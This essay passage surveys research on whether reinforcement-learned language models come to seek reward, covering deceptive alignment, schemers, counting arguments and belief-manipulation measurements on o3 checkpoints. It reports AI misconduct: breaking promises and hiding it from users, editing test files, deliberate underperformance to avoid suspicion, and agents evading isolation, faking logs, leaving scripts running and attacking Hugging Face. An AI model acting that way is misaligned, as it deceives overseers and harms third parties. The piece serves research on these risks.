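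How well the comparison with machine learning works depends on why animals don't pursue fitness. If feedback on fitness comes too late and too rarely, the comparison is poor, because a network in training gets a score after every episode. The argument about knowledge applies better to networks. A trained policy sees one episode at a time, while its parameters reflect millions of earlier ones, so a learned preference for some kind of answer may well score higher than the policy's own reasoning about what will score well. DragonGod's explanation, that the concept was missing, holds for the maze mouse but is doubtful for a language model whose training text includes descriptions of reinforcement learning.

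## Systems that already know what is being scored

The two-cue mouse had no input that meant "going right will be rewarded", but language models may have something close to one. Developers first train them to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called *pretraining*, and later apply reinforcement learning. By then a model has learned a lot about reinforcement learning, including how companies use it on models like the one being trained.

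*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes how a model that understands its situation could learn to predict its grader and aim at the grader's judgement instead of what its designers intended. Such a model is *reward-seeking*, meaning that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. The reward process is then another proxy, like the corner of the maze.

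### Two routes to the same objective

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described two ways that information about an objective can enter a system. Training can adjust the parameters until the objective is built into the system's goals. The system can also learn about the objective from its inputs, as it would any other fact about the world, and form a model of it. Training may then change the system's goal so that it "points to" that model, and from then on the system pursues whatever it believes the objective to be.

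Suppose a grader rewards short programs and then starts to reward long ones. A system that has brevity as a goal will keep writing short programs until further training changes it. A system that aims for whatever it believes the grader rewards will switch as soon as it learns about the new rule.

A pointer takes fewer bits to describe than a full objective because the system can look up the details when it needs them. But looking them up takes time on every run, so a learning process that favours short descriptions may favour the pointer, while one that favours speed may favour the built-in goal. A pointer also needs a model of reward to point to, which the maze mouse lacked but a language model probably has. *More variations on pseudo-alignment* warns that this route is very unstable because the pointer has to be exactly right. For example, "what the grader will reward" and "what the developers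 meant to reward" are similar, but they lead to different behaviour whenever the grader makes a mistake.

A system may also model the objective and keep a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot whose goal is to reach corner B of a small grid, while training rewards it for reaching corner A. The robot will run for five episodes, and the developers can modify it only after the first and second. If it goes to B in the first episode, they change its goal, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the other three. Hubinger and colleagues call this strategy of earning reward to avoid modification *deceptive alignment*. It requires a goal that extends beyond the current episode, some knowledge of the selection process, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end.

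Once a robot like this is good at acting as if it pursued the training objective, its real goal hardly affects its score, so training creates little pressure to change that goal. Hubinger and colleagues thought this outcome more likely than a goal that points to the objective, partly because most goals that fit the training data are not the objective.

### The argument that Turner withdrew

In his 2022 essay, Turner assumed a learner more like the mouse. He has since revisited the essay on his website, TurnTrout, because people kept asking whether cheating by language models had proved him wrong. He thinks it hasn't, but he no longer endorses one of his arguments.

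According to that argument, training strengthens the computations that lead to reward, so a system can make reward its main goal only if it thinks about reward early in training. But at that stage it knows nothing about reward, and by the time it learns about it, it will have other goals, just as people care about their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. Pretraining undermines this argument, because a language model starts reinforcement learning already knowing what reward is. The thought "this answer will get high reward" can therefore occur, lead to a good score and become more frequent.

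Turner gives two other reasons why he thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022. Pretraining teaches models the stereotype that clever AIs are always after reward, and a model that comes to regard itself as a clever AI may pursue reward too. Giving language models particular priorities has also turned out to be easier than he expected. A developer who wanted a model to prioritise reward could start by telling it to.

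Turner still denies that reward is by definition a trained system's goal, and that realistic reward functions represent goals. He also predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a system that mainly pursues reward. He argues that much of the apparent evidence against him comes from using the term "reward hacking" for two different behaviours. In *reward optimisation*, a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. In *specification gaming*, a system scores well through an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the answers to tests. Turner says that almost all the observed cases are specification gaming, and that Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials in an Anthropic experiment.

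The distinction is useful but harder to apply than these examples suggest. A model may hard-code answers because it has picked up a trick or because it predicts that the grader will accept them. Turner counts the second motive as reward optimisation even without tampering, and admits that nobody knows how to test for it reliably. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may be using the phrase loosely, imitating what it has learned about AIs, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake.

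Turner's formal prediction is narrower. To prove it wrong, a system must meet his 2022 definition of a reward optimiser, choosing reward over the completed task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks and after standard training. It must also try to influence the reward signal, by tampering with it or by deceiving whatever assigns the reward. A model that wrote every answer to suit the grader, without tampering or deceit, would not count. The prediction could therefore come true even if reward-seeking in the broader sense were common.

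### One coding task and three motives

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), AI safety researchers Mallen and Shlegeris provide a way to compare such motives. They describe a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. When a behaviour earns more reward, whatever produced it gains more influence over the system that the developers eventually deploy. A system can earn the highest reward by pursuing reward or selection itself, something that selection makes possible, or a well-chosen combination of things that lead to reward. "Motive" here is a way to predict behaviour, and doesn't imply that the network stores its goals in a separate part.

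Suppose a system must write a function that counts the days between two dates. Each of ten tests is worth one point, but one test wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. The reward model gives as many as two more points for an answer that looks good. A correct function passes nine tests, and a candid note about the tenth earns one point from the reward model, for a total of 10. A function with a special case for the faulty test, submitted with a confident summary, earns all 12.

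A model that wants reward predicts this and writes the special case. So does a model that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and expects a high score to get it deployed on powerful computers. Mallen and Shlegeris call a system with this kind of long-term plan a *schemer*. A third model never thinks about reward or deployment, but has learned to make failing tests pass and to sound sure of itself. They call its mix of motives a *kludge*. All three models earn 12, so training doesn't favor one over the others.

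The models behave differently from one another when the situation changes. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a high reward for something harmful or useless, such as deleting the project, even though accepting makes the model less likely to be deployed. The developers could also change the situation by deploying the model with access to a company's servers and no grader.

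| Motive | Faulty test in training | Full marks for deleting the project | Deployed with no grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for itself | Adds the special case | Deletes it | May act as if still in training |
| Digits of pi, with reward as a means | Adds the special case | Refuses, so as to be deployed | Uses the servers for pi if it expects to get away with it |
| Making tests pass and sounding confident | Adds the special case | Probably carries on with the function | Writes the function with a confident summary |

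These are idealised cases. A reward-seeking model might not believe the offer, a schemer might mistake a test for a real opportunity, and a real system could have all of these motives to some degree.

A model that only wanted to do what the user asked would earn 10, less than any of the three. The developers could correct the faulty test, or they could change the instructions to say that special cases are acceptable in this exercise, which researchers call *inoculation prompting*. Following the changed instructions would also earn 12. Without either remedy, training might preserve the model's desire to help but lead it to believe that users want special cases. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that this model would behave differently from one that wanted to pass tests no matter what, because the developers could correct it by convincing it that users don't want special cases.

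### Neighbours of reward

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that reward is one of several plausible goals of the same kind. Reward seems plausible because it is simple, applies to every task, and doesn't require a model to work out what the reward is good for. The same is true of wanting whatever strengthens the current action, or wanting to be the model that gets deployed. *Fitness-seekers* are systems that pursue any one of these goals for its own sake.

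The differences between them can affect which one training favours. Many algorithms strengthen an action according to its *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and an agent can have a reward of 1 now or 1.05 a step later. Waiting brings more total reward, but its discounted return is only 0.945. Training therefore favours an agent that pursues the return on each action, and takes the 1 now, over one that pursues total reward and waits. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. If that reward isn't discounted, the two goals lead to the same behaviour.

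A model that wants to be deployed would write the special case for the date function but refuse to delete the project. This is why Redwood Research thinks it is risky to worry only about models that seek reward. Developers who reject every model that fails an honest test may end up with one that seeks deployment, or one that seeks reward but has learned not to believe the offers.

Mallen says his model leaves out important influences. The largest is reflection. A system may think about its own goals and revise them, and he suggests this might be the dominant cause of AI motives. He also points out that much of what people want comes from culture rather than from selection on their ancestors' behaviour, and he expects something similar in AI systems once they can share memories and stay coherent for long enough. The order of events may matter too, since a model penalised for a crude hack early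 in training may never try a subtler version that would have scored better.

### Will varied training lead to reward?

Some critics of Turner's essay think that more capable models will tend to pursue reward because it is the most general goal that fits the training data. "Make the failing test pass" is useless on an essay question, but "do what will score well" applies to every task. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a mechanism that could produce this tendency. A model facing a new kind of task may have no specific trick for it but still be able to work out what will score well. Training then strengthens the general habit of working this out on every such task, while it strengthens a narrow trick on only a few.

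*Physics of RL* (2026) turns this into a toy model. On each attempt at a task, the system either reasons about reward or doesn't, and practice improves whichever approach it used. Let p be the probability that it reasons about reward, and g the amount by which this raises its success rate. With a plain policy gradient, the log-odds of such reasoning rise at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)g.

If g is 0.2, this is about 0.002 when p is 1% and 0.05 when p is 50%, so the habit grows about 25 times faster at 50% than at 1%. When p is 1%, the system tries to solve the task directly the other 99% of the time, so it gets better at that and g shrinks. With a single task, the rare habit may never become common.

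More tasks can change the result, because reasoning about reward on one task makes it more likely on others. If there are 100 equally useful tasks and each passes on a tenth of its effect to every other, the habit of reasoning about reward grows about 11 times as fast. In the simulations, the rarer this habit was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for it to win, and the relationship was close to a power law. This depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as direct skills do. According to the essay, its model is unrealistic in several ways, such as assuming that skills learned by one approach don't help the other, and a table listing the right action for every training task would earn a perfect score without representing reward at all.

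The generality argument is plausible, but "do what the developers want" is just as general a goal, and a system pursuing it loses points only when the grader and the developers disagree. If developers use only a few kinds of grader, a few proxies may be enough to score well. Training also stops well short of the best possible score. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning some hacks that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them.

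A model's behavior at the start of reinforcement learning may therefore matter a great deal. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the strategies a model tries first can determine which solution it learns. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a lot depends on whether this character would care about its score. Pretraining may even affect whose reward a model pursues. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) suggests that models may at first seek reward for every copy that shares their weights, because people usually write about an AI as a single individual with one name.

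### Counting goals

The opposite prediction often rests on a counting argument. In a 2023 report on scheming, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith argued that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score well, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific one. By this count, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer. By the same reasoning, schemers are more likely than reward-seekers, since wanting reward for itself is only one goal among many.

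Belrose and Pope reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible problems. Nearly every function that fits those examples gets almost all the other problems wrong, so by counting, one would expect the network to have learned nothing useful, but it generalised to new problems. Networks can also represent the bad functions. When other researchers deliberately trained networks to fail on new data, they found many that scored almost perfectly on the training set and did little better than chance elsewhere. Networks trained in the ordinary way on the same task scored 98.5% on new data.

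Any count of goals also depends on how one divides them up. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The puzzle has no single answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord, and counting goals has the same problem until someone specifies how training picks among them.

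One reader replied that friendly goals would be a tiny share of possible goals under almost any way of counting, unless one built them in. The author answered that most possible organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse have no legs, yet evolution produces legs quite easily. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks the evidence is weaker the less closely the count matches how training works. This seems more reasonable than claiming that counting provides no evidence.

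In the addition example, the new problems were only of the same kind as the training problems, and the maze mouse also did well on new mazes of the kind it had trained on. Belrose and Pope doubt that systems have precise inner goals at all, and think it is enough for a system to behave well in the situations it is likely to meet. Even if they are right, it is still unclear how a system will behave in situations that training didn't cover.

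### A proxy that training can't penalise

Distinguishing cases can't penalise a system for successfully seeking reward, but a language model has to predict its score before it answers. Let r(x, a) be the score for giving answer a to task x, and suppose a system always gives the answer with the highest predicted score, r̂(x, a). If its predictions are correct, it earns the highest available score on every task. This remains true when designers add tasks or change what the grader rewards, as long as the system predicts the new scores correctly.

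Small errors cost little. If every prediction is within ε of the true score, and the system picks a when the best answer is a*, then

r(x, a) ≥ r̂(x, a) − ε ≥ r̂(x, a*) − ε ≥ r(x, a*) − 2ε.

The system therefore loses at most 2ε on any task. Training can reduce this loss by making the predictions more accurate, without changing how the system uses them.

Suppose the designers correct the test about 1900. A model with a habit of writing special cases loses points if the special case fails the corrected test, and training weakens the habit. A model that predicts the grader correctly drops the special case immediately because it no longer raises the score, so its behaviour improves without any change in motive. If the designers add a penalty for special cases that a second program detects, this model will avoid the ones it expects the program to catch, but it may keep using others that still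 raise its score.

Training need not produce a reward-seeking model. A model that aims only to do the task well earns the same score when the grader is always right, and a model with a bundle of proxies can match that score when the grader makes mistakes, if the proxies happen to exploit all of them. Working out what the grader will reward also takes time, which matters if training rewards short or quick answers. A reward-seeking model that often mispredicts its grader can also lose to a model with good habits.

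Developers can select against reward-seeking with information that isn't part of the training score, such as honest tests or measurements of a network's internal activity. If they train on the results, those results become part of the metric, and a model that can predict them can take them into account. Mallen and Shlegeris think internal measurements may remain more reliable than tests of behaviour, because a model has much less control over how its internal activity looks than over its answers. They add that these measurements may still be too unreliable to train on, since ordinary overfitting can make them inaccurate even if the model isn't trying to manipulate them.

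## Measurements of reward-seeking in language models

Training scores can't show whether a model is reward-seeking as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares such models to the CoinRun agent, which appeared to pursue the coin until it was moved.

Many language models now reason in words before they answer, and this reasoning can show why they chose an answer. In one test, a user asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's model o3 (a copy saved partway through training) for an odd number. Data attached to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and returned an even number. The full paper on this research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that two o3 checkpoints reasoned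 about graders in 30–32% of transcripts on tests designed to provoke this. They took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts, so some of those actions came without any stated reasoning about graders.

The reasons a model gives also depend on what it learned earlier. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught copies of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, to follow a written constitution whose rules ranged from avoiding harm to preferring certain cheeses. They then used reinforcement learning to reward these copies, and the original model, for answering harmful requests phrased as maths problems. Both ended up giving harmful answers at about the same rate. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the copies with a constitution argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original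 model. Anyone who relied on this reasoning would have inferred different motives for behaviour that the same rewards had taught.

Telling a model in its prompt what the grader wants doesn't reliably reveal whether the model seeks reward, because capable models often recognise the test. One model chose to follow the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward this. A reward-seeking model can therefore pass the test.

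### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards would change what it does. The grader may score the model in training or in a test, or monitor it after deployment. The definition covers both models that value reward for its own sake and models that value it as a means to something else.

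The researchers trained a model a little further on thousands of invented articles, style guides and meeting transcripts to change its beliefs without using the prompt. The documents describe what various authorities prefer. In one, OpenAI's chief executive calls double quotation marks a commitment. The researchers left out any examples of AI models acting on these preferences because the trained model might imitate them.

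Giving a model one new belief about the grader isn't enough to show whether it seeks the grader's approval. Suppose the documents say that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, over ordinary loops. If the model starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers call the second possibility *belief transfer*, and it spoiled their early experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and switched to comprehensions.

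They therefore made two copies of each model. The first learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the second learned the reverse. Each copy read about 4,600 documents on each authority, with the amount of text closely matched. A model that serves users should write more loops in the first copy, whereas one that serves the grader should write more comprehensions. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of programs with comprehensions from the two copies, the measure is

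logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)).

A positive result means the grader has more influence than the users. The formula compares odds because a plain difference in percentages treats very different changes alike. A rise from 2% to 20% and a rise from 50% to 68% are both 18 points, but the odds grow about twelvefold in the first case and about twofold in the second. To avoid infinite values at 0% and 100%, the researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count.

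They repeated this with two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and cautious or fail-fast error handling. The authorities included the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law. The law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to follow it.

### A check on models with known aims

To test the new measure on models with known aims, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model to act for that party and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the party appeared to be its own goal, and trained it on the result.

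On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom the model was trained to please every time. The model trained to please graders used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when those preferences were reversed.

The model trained to please users gave a weaker result. The extra training moved it towards users, but it still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four kinds of coding test. The researchers attributed this to the model, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the habit of pleasing users was the hardest to instil. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the method was biased towards the grader, perhaps because the documents about graders were more convincing. Comparing versions of one model is safer than relying on any single figure, because a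 fixed bias in the documents would affect all the versions.

### Checkpoints from o3's training

The main comparison covers four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. The researchers separately trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

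On average, the grader gained influence relative to each of the other three authorities between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps among those three stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, one would expect all six gaps between pairs of authorities to grow. The researchers also concluded that several other explanations did not account for the grader's rise, including that longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to remember the documents.

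The rise was clearest on the short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise. It was smaller and less certain on more realistic programming exercises and on coding tasks that involved ethical dilemmas. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that these tasks may lead to less reward-seeking or be less likely to remind the model of the documents.

### Keeping a promise

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The agent needs a restricted file-editing tool to complete some code, but a supervisor will grant the necessary rights only if the agent promises never to use the tool. The agent can therefore finish the code only by breaking its promise.

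One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The agents broke their promise at these rates (the log-odds gaps follow from the percentages):

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
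|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

If the late checkpoint had been loyal to OpenAI's leadership, it would instead have broken more promises when the leadership wanted the task finished. In a second test, an agent had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing had little effect. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty had a large effect, lowering the rate to 9%. The researchers suspect that both sets of documents also made models more honest by mentioning honesty so often, since the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises after reading either set. That could explain some of the drop to 9%, but not why the late checkpoint responded so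 differently to the two sets.

In one run the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalled reading that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the automated tests would fail if it kept its word. It made the promise, used the tool anyway, and did not tell the user.

### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to get solutions accepted by editing the test files. The researchers compared each model with its original version on comprehensions and the short Python problems. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

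The synthetic documents didn't mention editing tests, so the training seems to have taught the models more than that specific behavior. Before seeing these measurements, Redwood had also noticed that the gpt-oss model learned to seek reward faster than the Kimi model and reasoned about it more openly. It is encouraging that the two assessments agree, though they compare only two models. The documents also described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company, such as Kimi.

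The 33-point figure comes from the ordinary, publicly released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so some responsiveness to graders exists outside unfinished checkpoints and models trained to cheat. But the figure is based on one style choice in short exercises, and biased documents could distort absolute figures like this one.

### Where the measure could go wrong

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* lists many limitations. Its evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, and most of its tasks are short. It also doesn't cover every authority a model might follow, so a model that prefers the grader to users might follow something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, more closely than either.

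The researchers assume that training a model on the documents changes only the intended beliefs. They didn't check this broadly by comparing the original and trained models on unrelated prompts. The trained model may also fail to apply the new belief during a complicated task. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a result near zero on another model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents failed to instill the belief.

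Most of the reported rates come from a single round of training on the documents. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with an earlier version of the method, comprehension rates ranged from 82% to 86%. But any two of the five rounds shared more than four fifths of their documents, so that range probably understates the variation. A more capable model might also notice that someone had planted a belief and hide how it would normally behave.

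### Grader awareness inside the network

Researchers can also look for reward-seeking in a network's internal activity, as Mini and colleagues did for cheese in the maze network. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* summarises several findings from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which are developer reports on a model's abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

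Anthropic studied Claude Fable 5 using linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's activations. The model represented easily exploited training environments differently from safer ones, and the difference grew over training. When the researchers adjusted the activations to suppress the representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping the model earn reward.

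However, Anthropic describes the changes as mostly superficial. They affected habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in bad behaviour when it suppressed the representation. It also found the representation less active in deployment than in training. These findings are more consistent with a model that tailors its presentation to graders than with one whose good conduct depends mainly on being graded.

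During testing, Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then handed in a worse solution on purpose because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was plainly thinking about how someone would judge its work, but a single episode can't show how often this happens or whether the model valued the score for its own sake.

### Teaching models to exploit their graders

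*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024, is an early experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for cheating to see what it would lead to. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for cheating by AI agents, cites it as evidence that rewarding simple forms of gaming can lead a model to tamper with its own reward. Turner cites the same experiment as evidence against reward optimisation, because the model tampered so rarely. Both readings are fair, but the model was older and much less capable than those in the 2026 studies.

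In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach models what reward models prefer. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the models then generalised to behave in line with those preferences. This shows that a belief about reward can guide behaviour, but because the researchers planted the belief, the experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces a model guided by one.

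In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking under conditions closer to ordinary training, using the kind of reinforcement learning that a company uses on its products. They found that models that learned to hack also behaved worse in unrelated situations. The Apollo Research and OpenAI team thinks such models may have come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly. Another explanation is that rewarding bad behaviour brings out a generally bad character. Both explanations fit the bad behaviour, but they predict different behaviour from a model that expects a reward for behaving well.

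*CheatBench* also describes a 2026 study by Qi and colleagues, who trained agents in deliberately vulnerable environments. In simulated tests, some of these agents attacked third parties' systems to get a higher reward.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A real attack followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the *flag*, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

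METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, traces this in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) to the agents' beliefs about how OpenAI would score them. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and wrongly believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they got the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive or alter this imagined scorer. Some learned to fake the record of their own commands, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small fakes of this kind. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed primarily aimed at understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers.

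In this incident, a false belief about a grader shaped the behaviour of hundreds of agents, much as synthetic documents shaped o3's behaviour in the experiments. But there was no comparison group with the opposite belief, so nobody can say how much of the behaviour the belief caused. The agents with impossible tasks also had no honest way to succeed, so it is hard to tell whether they wanted the score or wanted to complete the assignment.

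Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could help only the others, so wanting a high score for oneself doesn't explain everything they did. One agent planned to leave a script running that would report on the scorer after the agent had shut down. It reasoned that it would get nothing from the script, but that leaving it running would be altruistic. The agent that had first proposed such scripts deleted its own script minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too high. This mixture could come from agents that seek reward for all copies of themselves, or from a more ordinary tendency to help colleagues. METR found that agents joined the attack partly out of a general inclination to help their peers, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

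METR didn't investigate how training had produced this behaviour. The transcripts were also so long that its staff had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Training that generalised as intended

Reinforcement learning can also spread good behaviour beyond the situations it rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. This model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations than one given the same amount of training on the usual data alone, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

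In a stricter test, the special conversations were all about health. The resulting model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, including those for deception and reward hacking. On one set of impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This improvement from rewarding good medical advice is hard to explain if training teaches only narrow tricks.

The motive is still uncertain, because every evaluation has a grader, and a model that had become better at predicting what evaluators approve of would also improve on all of them. The coding result is evidence against this explanation if the model thought that cheating would score well, since a reward-seeker would then have cheated. It is much weaker evidence if the model recognised the task as a test of honesty. The method with two copies could help resolve this, but Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't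 manipulate the model's beliefs about graders. The Apollo Research and OpenAI team cites preliminary evidence from its earlier work that training against scheming generalised worse when a model was more aware of its graders.

Models may also lose their good behaviour when later training rewards something else. After Jagadeesh and colleagues trained their model and a comparison model to give unsafe medical advice, their model kept more of its good behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues found less protection when reinforcement learning directly rewarded a model for breaking its rules. Before this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of the requests phrased as maths problems. After 60 steps, the rate was 82%, compared with 60% for the models with a constitution, and by 120 steps the difference had nearly disappeared. Continuing to reward the constitution on some of the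 other prompts slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%.

A copy trained on a constitution without the rule against harm resisted about as long, so the rule can't explain the delay. Whether the constitution gave reasons for its rules also made little difference.

The models with a constitution also learned to cheat when Khursheed and colleagues trained them on programming tasks that rewarded it. But they still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks. So the new rewards overrode the earlier training most on tasks similar to the rewarded ones, and some effects of the earlier training remained on other tasks.

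### Do any of these systems meet Turner's criteria?

A result would disprove Turner's prediction only if a system given standard training reliably chose reward over completing the task and tried to influence the reward signal. A result doesn't count if researchers told the system to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.

| System | Chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time | Standard training | Tries to influence the scoring |
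|---|---|---|---|
| Late o3 checkpoint | Suggestive on one task | Largely, apart from the added documents | Reads graders, but no tampering shown |
| Redwood's gpt-oss-120b | Not tested | Debatable | Yes, edits the test files |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | Not tested | Not established | Yes, tries to deceive the scorer |

The first condition is the hardest to judge. The 87% figure is above 70% but doesn't meet the condition, because breaking the promise brought both the reward and a finished task. The opposite version of the test is more relevant, because the checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and so had to choose between the reward and the task. It broke its promise in only 9% of runs. In the rest, it apparently gave up the task for the reward it expected.

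This looks like the choice Turner describes, but a model that values honesty would behave the same way. The early checkpoint kept its promise 76% of the time under the same belief, but its behaviour depended much less on the grader. Both checkpoints would therefore count as reward optimisers under a 70% threshold on this task. When the researchers tested o3 checkpoints on a wider set of tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, 39–42% of their actions were aimed at the grader, well below Turner's threshold.

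A more informative test would use synthetic documents to teach a model that the grader rewards something worthless, such as an empty file, while users and the leadership want a working program. If the model then submitted empty files on many kinds of task, it would be choosing reward over doing the task, and a preference for honesty couldn't explain that choice.

The condition about influencing the scoring is the easiest to meet. Redwood's model rewrote the tests that determined its reward, and the ExploitGym agents put enormous effort into deceiving a scorer. They had only imagined that scorer, and as part of an evaluation, so a strict reader could object that they never influenced a reward signal. It is less clear whether the training condition is met. Redwood used ordinary rewards for accepted solutions, but it did so on tasks where editing the tests worked, to produce a model that cheats.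 METR's investigation didn't examine how OpenAI's agents had acquired their habits.

None of these systems is known to meet all three conditions, so Turner's prediction still stands. He has also set a harder version, which requires evidence that the behaviour doesn't come from imitating stories about AI. Researchers could provide this by repeating the result in a model whose training text never mentioned AI, by removing the stereotype of the badly behaved AI and finding that the behaviour remains, or by otherwise showing that reinforcement learning alone produced it. All the models in these experiments learned from text that describes graders and rewards at length.
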